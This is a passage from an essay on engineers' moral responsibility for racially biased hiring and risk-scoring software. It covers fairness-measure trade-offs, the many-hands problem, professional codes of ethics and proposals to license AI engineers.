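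LeCun soon clarified that he had not meant data was the only cause of bias. In tweets collected by The Gradient, he also listed the features, the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment, but maintained that the bias in PULSE came from the data. The computer scientist Charles Isbell replied that talk of biased data takes responsibility away from the designer, who should consider the assumptions built into an algorithm. That is a fair criticism of how people use the explanation, since a flaw in the data sounds like something the engineer found rather than something she did. But LeCun's own view would not excuse Maya. He also wrote that engineers introduce bias as soon as they design features by hand, and she picked distance from home by hand.

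LeCun and his critics also disagreed about who should worry about bias. He wrote that its consequences were "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in an academic paper", and Synced took him to mean that engineers, more than researchers, needed to choose their data carefully. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that research sets the norms for what engineers deploy, and that failing to test PULSE on people of colour was negligent. LeCun replied that he had never denied that research helps set norms.

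LeCun was right about severity, because a strange picture of Obama does less damage than a wrongful arrest. But product engineers build on what researchers release, and The Verge noted that many commercial systems use research data and algorithms without adjusting for racial disparities. An engineer who does this does not fulfill her duty by trusting the researcher, and the researcher could have warned her with little effort. During the dispute, the Duke team added to its paper a discussion of the bias and a model card, a short document that describes how a model performs for different groups and conditions. It is reasonable to demand this of anyone who publishes a component for others to use.

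The exchange had become personal by then. LeCun asked for a discussion without emotion, which many researchers found condescending towards a Black woman who was an expert on the subject. He left Twitter at the end of the month. Gebru had put her position more calmly in a conference tutorial shortly before. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, and that engineers and scientists "can't really shy away from that fact".

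### Who should choose a measure of fairness

If fairness is partly a social question, engineers may be the wrong people to define it. ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, shows why the definition matters, because both sides had correct figures but measured fairness differently. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same proportion of those who received it reoffended.

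For example, suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will do what the tool is trying to predict, and in group B, 300 will. These people are the true cases, and their share of a group is its base rate, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the true cases, and 70% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
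|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

In group A, the 350 correct flags must make up 70% of all flags, so there are 500 flags and 150 of them are wrong. Group A has 500 people who are not true cases, so its false positive rate is 30%. In group B, the same steps give 90 wrong flags among 700 people, or about 12.9%. An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups on the two measures that Northpointe's defenders and many customers would check first.

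No programming trick can avoid this. Chouldechova derived the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of true cases the tool misses. The FPR is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A and 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.129 for group B. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

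Equalising the false positive rates makes the tool worse on another measure. If group A's rate fell to 12.9% and 70% of the flags there were still correct, the tool would catch only 30% of the true cases in group A, against 70% in group B. Alternatively, group B's rate could rise to 30% while the tool still caught 70% of the true cases there, but only half of the 420 people it flagged in group B would be true cases.

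Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The first, calibration, requires that about 40% of the people in each group who score 40% are true cases, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who are not true cases. A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those situations nearly holds. The result also applies to human judges who assign probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend which condition to give up.

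Mathematics therefore cannot settle how to distribute a tool's mistakes among innocent members of one group, innocent members of another and the people harmed when the tool misses a true case. In a democracy, such decisions usually belong to elected bodies, which can hear from everyone affected, decide in public and be voted out. If Maya, who is unelected, chose a measure by herself, she would be making policy for thousands of people, and another engineer might choose differently for another employer. The argument also gives her a partial defence, since it is unreasonable to blame someone for failing to meet conflicting requirements.

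This is a good argument about the final choice of measure, but the engineer is still responsible for several other things, including the tool's accuracy. If better data raised both of the 70% figures to 90%, the tool would wrongly flag 50 people in group A instead of 150, and 30 in group B instead of 90. The false positive rates would fall to 10% and 4.3%. Group A's rate would still be more than twice group B's, but far fewer people would be harmed, and no theorem rules out that improvement.

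The base rates may also depend on a design choice. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in these tools as future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates results from policing. An engineer who accepts arrests as a measure of crime, or leaving a job within a year as a measure of poor work, has helped to create the conflict between fairness measures that she then cannot resolve. Cooper and colleagues criticise Northpointe for answering the charge of bias by pointing to the incompatibility of fairness measures and to one measure on which its tool did well, which drew attention away from the people who had designed and sold the tool.

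An engineer who waits for the legislature is also making a choice, because a tool sold before any law specifies a measure still distributes its errors in some way. A national rule may take a long time, since the American government is withdrawing its support for disparate impact. The engineer can refuse to make the choice secretly. Maya can calculate the main measures, show them to her managers and the customer in terms they understand, and record which one they picked.

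*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) assigns developers only some of the decisions about a system. In its example of a robot that cares for the elderly, society decides whether robots should do this at all, a company's management decides whether to build one, a project team decides what it should be able to do, and the developers decide how to implement it. By then the important decisions have been made, but the developers might still find a way for the robot to use video without storing it. In another example, a customer wants birds kept off a property. The engineers don't have to decide whether it is right to restrict birds, but they do choose between spikes, a falcon and a high-pitched noise.

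Gogoll and colleagues add an exception, which matters for Maya, that an engineer who realises the people above her may have overlooked a major ethical issue has a duty to find out whether they have. Under the legitimacy argument, then, legislators and regulators have a forward-looking responsibility to choose, but the engineer is still responsible for telling them and her employer that there is a choice to make.

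### Many hands

Even if everyone agreed on the right measure, a tool that failed it would usually be the work of many people. The political theorist Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" among government officials. People usually respond by holding either those at the top or the whole group responsible. Thompson rejected both responses as distortions and argued for judging each official by what that person caused and could have avoided.

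Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and made it the first of four barriers to accountability. Companies divide development among teams, the teams use other people's software, the finished system depends on further systems, and the hardware may also be at fault. The second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards. The third is blaming the computer, which can't be a moral agent. The fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it in their licence terms.

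*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, by Nissenbaum and three colleagues, revisits the barriers to accountability and finds that machine learning has raised them. One group may define the problem, another choose a model built elsewhere, a third train it many times and pick the best version, and a fourth monitor it in use. Developers can also present errors as statistically inevitable. If a skin cancer detector is 94% accurate, as promised, they can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected 6%.

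A promise of average accuracy can hide a racial harm. Suppose a system examines 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with dark skin, and makes 600 errors, half of them on dark-skinned patients. It is 94% accurate overall, but it is wrong about 30% of the dark-skinned patients and about 3% of the others. Each error may have been unavoidable, but somebody decided to promise an average and not to check the error rate for each group.

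Research on supply chains extends the problem from teams within a company to companies that may never deal with one another directly. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes systems that depend on several organisations connected by flows of data, and says that an "accountability horizon" limits what each can see. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, found that AI supply chains lack the usual arrangements that other industries use to isolate and correct failures. Records are poor and standards are few, so every participant can plausibly blame another, which the paper calls a "nobody's fault" environment. Outsiders also struggle to find out who supplies whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented relatively few of these relationships.

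*No One to Blame* (2026), the most pessimistic account, describes nine categories of conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability for AI. In one, so many roles, teams and levels of management share responsibility that no single person can be identified as answerable.

Whether shared causation removes individual responsibility depends on the case. Suppose first that the gap would not have occurred without both Maya's distance input and the firm's cut-off, and that both she and the firm knew what would happen. The firm's involvement does not excuse Maya. A court may split the damages between them, but blame does not divide in the same way. When two people knowingly cover up a fault, neither is only half as guilty as someone who does it alone.

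Suppose a colleague had also added applicants' postcodes to the model, and that either the postcodes or the distances alone would have produced the whole gap. Maya and her colleague could each say that the result would have been the same without their own choice. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse worked for one person, it would work for each in turn, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Both Maya's choice and her colleague's meet that test.

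In a third version, a supplier tests its component properly, Maya tests her tool on the data she could get, and the firm follows the instructions, but the parts interact in a way that none of them could have predicted. This leaves a real gap in responsibility, because none of the three is to blame for a harm they all contributed to. The gap exists because nobody could have known, and the number of people involved matters only because it makes such ignorance more common. It closes once the firm sees its own figures, because someone then knows and can act.

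People often describe the harm too broadly, which exaggerates the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, it may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage as a whole, but quite possible to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions. Likewise, somebody at Maya's company cancelled the comparison of scores by race, even though nobody there caused racial inequality in warehouse work.

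The many-hands argument is strongest for the harm that remains after this exercise. Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members' combined faults account for. Blaming a junior engineer for all of it would be unjust, but blaming only the organisation would excuse the people who knew. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee an organisation's procedures and change them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if these overseers do nothing. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the knowledge often comes from friendly colleagues. Maya's company could, for example, give Tom the job of checking every release for racial disparities. It would also have to give him the data and the power to delay a release, because otherwise he would be blamed for disparities he could not find or prevent.

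*No One to Blame* is right that organisations can make it impossible to find anyone answerable, but someone may still have been responsible. Companies could also organise the work differently. Hopkins and colleagues stress that people designed these supply chains and could design them to take account of harm. Cooper and colleagues think that many, if not all, of the people involved could in principle be accountable. As evidence of some progress, they note that computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination as an unavoidable bug, but came to expect one another to correct it.

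### Employees who can be overruled

An engineer may know about a disparity, have contributed to it and still be unable to stop it. Her manager sets the deadline, her employer owns the code, and if she refuses to finish the work, someone else can quickly do it. It seems wrong for an employee to take the blame when the company makes the decisions and keeps the profit. A company that could pass blame to its employees would also have less reason to change.

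Even people whose job is to raise ethical problems may have little power. Widder writes that companies tend to apply their ethical principles while engineers are building a system, long after someone senior has agreed to build it for a particular client. Ethics reviewers often can't cancel the project, and proposing to cancel it is awkward in a company that makes its money by selling software. He cites an analysis of seven sets of principles from technology companies and related groups, which found that none of them treated business decisions as needing as much scrutiny as design decisions.

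Gebru's departure from Google suggests that objecting can put a person's job at risk. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out in December 2020 after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology central to its business. According to Fortune (2020), Google insisted that she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest. That support came after she had left, and few engineers could count on anything like it.

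But "I had no choice" is seldom literally true. Thompson compares officials who say it to Aristotle's sea captain, who in a storm must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose his options but is still responsible for which one he takes. Limited power therefore changes what Maya can fairly be blamed for. If her manager has decided to ship the tool, she can't be at fault for failing to stop him, but she may be at fault for not doing something she could have done.

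The easiest option is to object. Maya can send her manager the figures showing that the tool wrongly rejects 55% of able Black applicants and 25% of able white ones, and ask for a decision. This takes an hour, and she may lose some goodwill, or a promotion if the manager bears grudges. It will often be enough, because the manager may not have known. Objecting with colleagues, as Google's employees did over the military contract, is safer than objecting alone. Widder reports that the Tech Workers Coalition, a group with ties to trade unions, wants workers to have a protected right to raise concerns about how customers will use what the workers build.

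Maya can also document what she found, what she recommended and who decided otherwise. This takes more time, and managers may resent a written record that an applicant's lawyer could read. But it makes her part easier to separate from everyone else's, and Tom will need it when he takes over. If she keeps the record private, it protects only her. The information can help the applicants only if it reaches somebody who can change the tool or stop using it.

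An engineer who refuses to work on the tool takes a greater risk. She may lose her job, and her replacement may be less careful. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have done it" defeats that excuse for taking part, but it doesn't show that refusing would help any applicant. Widder suggested that engineers with unresolved concerns find work elsewhere, since they were in high demand and would lose little or no pay. That advice depends on the job market and is of little use to an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer.

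Reporting the problem outside the company, to the customer, a regulator or a journalist, is usually the most dangerous course. Maya could lose her job, struggle to find another and face a claim that she broke a confidentiality agreement. How far the law protects her depends on where she lives and what she reports. Outside reporting may also be the only thing that helps if her managers know about the disparity and intend to hide it.

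How far an engineer is obliged to go in objecting depends on the harm as well as on what she could lose by objecting. If the tool's effect is small and the firm can correct it later, a written objection is probably all anyone could fairly demand. If the product is a face-matching system that will lead police to arrest the wrong people, an engineer who objects once and then finishes the work is harder to defend. Her employer is more to blame than she is in either case, and even more so if it punishes people who warn it.

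## What the professional codes require and how far they bind

Maya could object to her manager more easily if she could point to a rule that other engineers had also agreed to follow. Davis thought this was a main use of a professional code. Several professional societies have written codes for people who make software, and parts of them clearly apply to her screening tool. But the societies have little power over members who ignore the codes, and none over engineers who never joined.

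### The ACM Code

The code that deals most directly with biased systems comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners. The ACM has nearly 100,000 members and expects all of them to follow the code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The current version, ACM (2018), has 25 principles, each a short command followed by guidance on what it means. When principles conflict, the public good comes first.

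Principle 1.2 of the ACM code is to avoid harm, defined as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". This includes unintended harm, even when it results from carrying out an assigned task. Those responsible must undo or reduce the harm as far as they can, which is a forward-looking responsibility. Professionals must also report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, ACM accepts that it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, though it warns that misguided reports can also do harm.

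Principle 1.4, "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", contains two duties. The first concerns how professionals treat people, and bans "prejudicial discrimination" on grounds such as race, color and ethnicity. "Prejudicial" probably means that the discrimination stems from prejudice, but it can also mean harmful, in which case the ban might cover unintended discrimination too. The second duty concerns what professionals build. They should avoid creating systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people", and failing to design for inclusiveness "may constitute unfair discrimination". This duty does not depend on motive, so it covers unintended racial disparities, or at least severe ones. ACM adds that even a careful decision process needs some way for people to seek redress, which the logistics firm's automatic rejections apparently lacked.

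Principle 2.5 of the ACM Code of Ethics requires professionals to evaluate computer systems and their impacts thoroughly, including possible risks. It calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. The guidance does not mention race, but an evaluation of a hiring tool that ignored its effects on racial groups would hardly be thorough.

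Principle 3.7 concerns systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, and it applies mainly to people in leadership roles. They should set policies for fair access, including for people the systems may have excluded, and keep track of how society uses them, because their duties may change as more people adopt the systems. If no suitable standard of care (the level of caution below which conduct counts as negligent) exists, professionals have a duty to ensure that one is developed. If half the employers in a city came to use Maya's tool, her company's leaders could no longer excuse themselves by saying that the industry had no accepted test for racial disparity.

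The last two principles deal with compliance. Under 4.1, professionals who recognise a breach should try to resolve it, by talking to the person they think is responsible if that is reasonable. Reporting a colleague is optional, since under 4.2 ACM members only "should consider" reporting a breach to ACM, which may then take action.

Much of this was already in the previous Code, from 1992, which directed members to avoid harm and to undo harm they had not intended. Its principle on discrimination had the same heading, but the guidance under it was largely about giving everyone equal access to computers. By 2016, computers were affecting many people who never used one. The task force that revised the Code explained in ACM's *Making a Positive Impact* (2016) that computers used to print bills and now made decisions about who got an audit or a heart transplant. The task force added principle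 3.7 and a clause that puts the public good first.

The task force also observed that many developers now had less individual control over what a project would do, which is one of the main arguments for excusing them. ACM nevertheless asked more of individuals. In her letter introducing the new Code, its president wrote that assuring society of ethical conduct had become "the personal responsibility of every professional in our industry".

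The first draft of the revised ACM code changed 1.4 to tell members not to discriminate "unfairly", because "discriminate" can simply mean to judge. Critics thought the extra word would give a loophole to people seeking to justify unfair discrimination, and ACM restored the 1992 wording in the second draft. The wording matters for hiring software because every screening tool discriminates in the neutral sense, and people mostly disagree about which kinds of discrimination are unfair.

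The second draft also extended the Code from ACM members to everyone who works professionally in computing, and renamed its "moral imperatives" as "ethical principles" to make them less prescriptive. Many commenters wanted definitions of "harm" and "public good", but the task force refused, arguing that social values change and that a competent professional should be able to reflect on what such terms mean. It also turned down requests for rules specific to artificial intelligence, although the final text includes the sentence on machine learning in 2.5. The Code has no definite rule about racial disparity.

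### Three other codes

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly produced the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (1999), which a group led by Gotterbarn wrote. ACM still lists it among its policies. IEEE, a worldwide society of electrical and computer engineers, also has a shorter code for engineers in all its fields, revised in 2020. In Britain, the trustees of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, approved its current Code of Conduct, BCS (2022), in June 2022. A BCS working group reviews the code annually, but the 2022 wording was still on the BCS website in July 2026. By contrast, the British institution for civil engineers, ICE (2026), overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of AI.

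| Code | How the engineer treats people | What her software does to people | When employer and public interest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2018 | No prejudicial discrimination or harassment | Avoid systems that disenfranchise or oppress | Public good first; whistle-blowing may be necessary |
| Software Engineering Code, 1999 | No unfair treatment out of irrelevant prejudice | Approve only software that is safe, tested and does not diminish quality of life | Public interest first; disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities |
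| IEEE, 2020 | No discrimination or harassment | Put public safety, health and welfare first | Promptly disclose dangers to the public |
| BCS, 2022 | No discrimination in professional activities | Have due regard for others' wellbeing; promote equal access to IT | Tell the employer the likely risks and consequences |

An engineer can fulfil the duties in the second column by treating colleagues and customers decently. Maya could be courteous to everyone she met and still build a tool that rejected qualified Black applicants.

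IEEE's code is the weakest on unintended disparity. IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990) committed members to treat people fairly regardless of race and to avoid injuring others "by false or malicious action". IEEE has since prohibited harassment and added sexual orientation and gender identity to the protected characteristics, but the rule on injury still covers only falsehood, malice and abuse, not a careless choice of inputs. The 2020 revision also mentions ethical design and the effects of intelligent systems on society. A member could argue from this that a biased hiring tool damages public welfare, but she would have to make that connection herself.

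The BCS code's rule on carelessness covers Maya's case better than its rule on discrimination does. Members must avoid injuring other people's employment by "negligent action or inaction", and skipping a comparison of scores by race could well be negligent inaction. They must also have regard for the legitimate rights of third parties, meaning anyone their work might affect, even people unaware of it, which includes the rejected applicants. The discrimination rule tells members to conduct their own work without discrimination on grounds such as race "or of any other condition or requirement". That last phrase resembles the definition of indirect discrimination in Britain's Race Relations Act 1976, so the drafters may have had disparate impact in mind. But few members would read it that way, because it comes at the end of a list of personal characteristics.

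The Software Engineering Code does not address racial disparity in what software does. Its nearest provision is that engineers should consider disability, economic disadvantage and other factors that can reduce access to the benefits of software. The Code's rule on approval may be more useful, because it requires an engineer to have a well-founded belief that software is safe and has passed appropriate tests before she approves it. Maya therefore could not approve her tool merely because nobody had shown her a problem.

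This code also gives the most support to engineers who disagree with their employers. They serve an employer's interests only as far as the public interest allows, and managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. BCS asks much less of a member whose judgement conflicts with the employer's instructions. The member must point out the likely risks and consequences, but the code gives no instruction for when the employer goes ahead anyway. Members must not withhold information about how a product performs unless they have a lawful duty of confidentiality, which many engineers' contracts impose. BCS states that its code governs the individual's conduct, not the ethics of the employer's business.

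### Maya's tool under the ACM Code

ACM's booklet applies the Code to fictional cases in four steps: consider who is affected, analyse how the principles apply, review the possible actions, and evaluate the decision. In Maya's case, the steps are fairly definite about finding out what the tool does and telling people, but much less definite about what would be fair and how much she must risk.

She would start by listing the people her tool affects. The list includes rejected applicants, because the ACM regards everyone as a stakeholder in computing. When the interests of groups conflict, the ACM asks professionals to give more attention and priority to those who are less advantaged, but it does not explain how much more. A lower cut-off for everyone would help able Black applicants but also let through more people who cannot do the job. A different model might reduce errors for Black applicants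 and increase them for white ones, some of whom are poorer.

Principle 2.5 requires Maya to investigate the tool's effects before release, and for a hiring tool that should include comparing racial groups. If she has no data on race, she should ask for it. If she can't get it, principle 1.3 requires her to disclose the limitation, so she must tell her managers that nobody has made the comparison and make sure the customer learns this too. However, principle 1.6 allows professionals to collect only the minimum personal information necessary. Maya can argue that the comparison makes data on race necessary, but ACM leaves that judgement to her.

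Suppose she gets the data and finds the false positive rates of 25% and 55%. Rejecting able people partly because of where they live is a significant harm and hard to justify, so the tool probably breaches 1.2 and 1.4. If distance did predict who would quit, the case would be harder, because the Code does not settle whether harm from accurate predictions that reflect past injustice is "unjust". It also does not favour equal selection rates over equal false positive rates.

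She must report the figures to her manager. If he orders the release anyway, she may refuse to continue, because under principle 2.6 her own ethical judgement "should be the final guide" to whether she works on an assignment. It is less clear that she must refuse. Going outside the company "may be necessary", but under principle 1.7 she may disclose confidential evidence of a violation only to "appropriate authorities", which probably include the EEOC but not a journalist. The Code gives no guidance on how likely she must be to lose her job before silence becomes excusable.

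Unlike Maya, her managers can withdraw a product. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported that the Code urges companies and their staff not to market some products whose ill effects they cannot reduce. The Code also gives leaders a heightened responsibility to uphold its principles.

Once the firm has found the gap, "those responsible" must undo or reduce the harm under 1.2, but the Code has no method for deciding who they are or how to divide the work. Maya can remove the distance input and tell the firm which rejected applicants it should look at again, but only the firm can reopen their applications. If Tom has replaced her, he must report the problem even if he does not count as one of those responsible for it, because the Code requires any professional who sees signs of risk to report them.

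### Whose interests the codes protect

In *Whose Side Are Ethics Codes On?* (2020), Anne Washington and Rachel Kuo questioned whether professional bodies can speak for the public. They analysed how codes of data ethics from companies and professional associations described their intended beneficiaries, and interviewed community organisers. They found that the codes tended to equate consumers with society as a whole and largely omitted people's power to act for themselves. They argued that a code that prioritises consumers may give vulnerable people the lowest priority. They coined the term "digital differential vulnerability" for the way data technology exposes some groups to more harm than others.

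Maya's case shows why this matters. The consumer of her tool is the logistics firm, which may be perfectly satisfied with it.

However, the charge is only partly fair as a criticism of the ACM Code's wording. The Code names all people as stakeholders, and the ACM task force based its priority for the less advantaged on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. The BCS code protects third parties who may not know that a system exists. These provisions favor the people a system harms over its customers.

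The complaint about power is harder to answer. ACM asks professionals to seek review from stakeholders "whenever appropriate", and the professional or her employer usually decides when that is. The task force invited comments from ACM members and interested outsiders when it revised the Code, but warehouse applicants were unlikely to see an invitation in a computing magazine. Defenders can rightly reply that a profession's code has to bind its members and can't by itself give outsiders a vote, but this leaves the people most likely to suffer racial harm dependent on engineers' goodwill.

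### Enforcement

Anyone affected could in principle complain about an ACM member. Under the procedure as it stood in 2022, ACM normally required complaints within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of its ethics committee could dismiss the complaint, offer the member a chance to make amends or begin an inquiry. If the case reached a hearing before the full ACM Council, any sanction needed the votes of three-quarters of all council members. Possible sanctions included a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from publishing with ACM, and expulsion. ACM's president decided appeals, but a committee now does so.

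These penalties are serious for some people. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on human-computer interaction, warns that violators can also lose awards and leadership positions, which an academic's career may depend on. The penalties may matter less to Maya, who might never have been to an ACM conference.

ACM, which has nearly 100,000 members, reported in early 2023 that it received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code, of which 2 to 5 were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The committee that handles plagiarism and other publishing misconduct received about 100. The figures do not show how many of the Code complaints, if any, concerned biased software, and ACM generally shares details only with those who need to know. Its examples of serious misconduct are harassment, abuse of power and manipulation of peer review. Complaints are probably rare because people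 harmed by a system don't know who wrote it or that ACM takes complaints, though it is possible that members rarely build harmful systems.

A complaint about Maya would face several obstacles. If she had never joined ACM, it could not discipline her. The firm took six months to find the gap, so the normal time limit for complaining about her failure to test before release would probably have passed. ACM could also decline the case if the applicants had sued. Even a successful complaint would bring them no job or money, since ACM deals with violations of its policies and cannot redress harm to individuals. The procedure would not cover her employer, because it is a company.

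A code could still work without punishment by changing engineers' decisions, but in one experiment, telling participants to consider the ACM Code had no observed effect. A code may also help engineers who already want to object. The ACM Code discourages retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, but ACM cannot make an employer rehire someone.

BCS has stricter written rules. A member who learns that another member has broken the code must notify BCS immediately, and the society can expel offenders. But its leaders have acknowledged its limits, especially when discussing the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of British sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. BCS (2024) promised to discipline any member whom the investigations found to have fallen short, but admitted that "we can't stop people from practising, as we don't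 regulate them". According to UKAuthority, it also pledged that once the public inquiry ended, it would revoke the chartered status, a mark of professional standing, of any member who had breached the code. By then, the first prosecutions were more than twenty years old. When the inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025, BCS said the scandal had exposed the lack of a mature whistle-blowing culture and of meaningful codes of conduct.

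### Licensed professions and the failed exam

A doctor or licensed engineer has more to lose, because a licensing body can take away the right to practise. In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed the fatal change to the support rods, but a licensed engineer had put his seal on the drawings, and he and a colleague lost their Missouri licences. Several firms had contributed to the failure, but the seal identified who had accepted responsibility for the structure's safety. No comparable rule requires a named engineer to certify a hiring tool.

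Engineering licensing covers fewer people than this case suggests. Many American states exempt engineers who work on their employers' products, so someone who designs cars for a manufacturer usually needs no licence. Maya works for a company that sells a product, so the ordinary rules for engineers might not have covered her even if her state had applied them to software.

The United States has tried licensing software engineers. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam for software engineers followed in 2013. It was introduced by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams for American engineers. By early 2018, only 81 people had taken it across five sittings, and the council discontinued it after a last sitting in April 2019. The exam failed largely because few programmers needed a licence to work, so its failure is weak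 evidence about what would happen if the law required one.

Some computing professionals opposed licensing on principle. In 1999, ACM's council called it premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The field had not agreed on what knowledge would reliably make someone a safe software engineer, so a licence might have given the public false confidence. This objection is now somewhat weaker for racial disparities, because there are well-known ways to compare a tool's results across groups, but there is still no agreement on which disparities are acceptable.

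### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt took the comparison with medicine further. By then, dozens of organisations had published principles for AI, which were converging on a set similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this agreement was misleading because medicine has four things AI development lacks: a shared aim of improving the patient's health, which doctors have a duty to put first; a long professional history with established norms; proven methods for turning principles into practice; and legal and professional ways to hold practitioners accountable.

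The difference in aims is especially damaging to the codes. A doctor who puts her patient first is usually also doing what the hospital employs her to do. Maya's company employs her to satisfy the logistics firm, not the applicants. Putting the public first may therefore bring her into conflict with her employer, which seldom happens to a doctor who follows medical ethics. Mittelstadt also argued that abstract principles hide disagreement. Everyone can endorse fairness while meaning different things by it, as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

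Gotterbarn and his colleagues answer the complaint about vagueness by saying that the Code "has not been designed as an algorithm for solving ethical problems", as ACM quoted him in 2018. A code precise enough to settle Maya's case might be wrong for a hospital or a bank, and doctors also have to exercise judgement. The steps for applying the Code are at least the beginning of a method. Defenders can add that medicine took a long time to build its institutions, and that a younger occupation can sensibly start with a code.

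These replies show that codes can be useful, which Mittelstadt need not deny, but not that a code is enough when the company controls the work and faces no penalty under it. He recommended paying more attention to the ethics of organisations and considering licences for people who develop high-risk AI. The first would make the company answerable for what it tells Maya to build, while the second would put Maya herself in a position more like that of a doctor, who needs a licence to practise.

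### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues for licensing. She attributes the problem mainly to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She opens with the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers built hundreds of AI tools within months, some in as little as four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in the tools' training or testing and judged that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

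Under Sharma's proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, which experts in each field would write and update. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints from colleagues or the public, and engineers whose work fell below the minimum standard of care could lose their livelihoods. Sharma sees licensing as an addition to regulation and lawsuits. She thinks governments often lack the expertise to regulate the details of design, and that lawsuits usually come after the damage.

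If Maya were licensed and the rules required her to compare error rates by race, she could not excuse skipping the comparison by saying that her specification left it out. She could also tell her manager that releasing the tool would be malpractice and that she would lose her licence. Sharma expects professional rules to make engineers more willing to refuse such orders and to let them discuss risks with colleagues outside their companies.

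People in the industry have made similar demands. BCS wants chartered status to become a licence to practise in key areas of computing such as AI, with regular renewal. In *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, O'Sullivan (2026) reported a speech in which the society's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI with medicine, law and engineering and said that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward". In a survey, four out of five BCS members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification for AI. People who join a professional body probably value qualifications more than most programmers do, though, and wanting training is very different from wanting to risk one's livelihood.

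One objection to Sharma is that a tribunal needs standards to judge engineers by, and the field has few. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has proposed holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice law but, according to Sharma, doubts whether AI engineering is mature enough for this. She replies that immaturity is a reason to professionalise, because the process would force engineers to agree on standards. Her reply is persuasive for testing and record-keeping, but less so for the choice between measures of fairness. More expertise would not settle that choice, and it arguably belongs to legislators rather than a licensing board.

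Licensing can also protect existing licence holders, who have an interest in limiting competition, because long courses and expensive exams keep out newcomers who can't afford them. If Black engineers were less able to meet the costs, licensing meant to reduce bias in software might leave fewer of them building software. Sharma acknowledges that professions can become anticompetitive and recommends ways to prevent it. She also argues that even severe critics of professions accept them where the work demands great expertise, customers can't judge its quality and mistakes affect society at large. Hiring software fits that description reasonably well. The state could also lower the barriers by paying for training or requiring a licence only for high-risk systems.

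It is also unclear who would need a licence. Maya would, but the manager who chose the goal and the customer's employee who moved the cut-off to 60 might not. Lena would probably be exempt because she gave away her distance calculator and Sharma's rule applies to commercial products, although companies would go on using her code. A company might have one licensed engineer approve the work of fifty others. That would identify someone to blame, as the seal did in Kansas City, but the engineer could do little good without enough time to inspect the work.

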